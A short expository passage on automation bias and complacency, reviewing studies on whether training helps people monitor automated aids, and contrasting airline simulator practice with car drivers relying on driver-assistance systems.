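Telling people to pay attention is unlikely to be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, monitoring got worse with experience. After long practice with a system that rarely fails, people may mostly learn that they don't need to check it.

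Practice that includes failures is more promising. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard it could fail. This suggests that the conclusion about training is too broad, at least for complacency.

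The experiment was small, and it can't show how long the benefit would last over months of using a reliable system. Airlines can regularly send pilots back to a simulator to practise handling failures. Car owners have no equivalent, and a driver who has never seen her car fail to detect a stopped vehicle may have only the warning in the manual.
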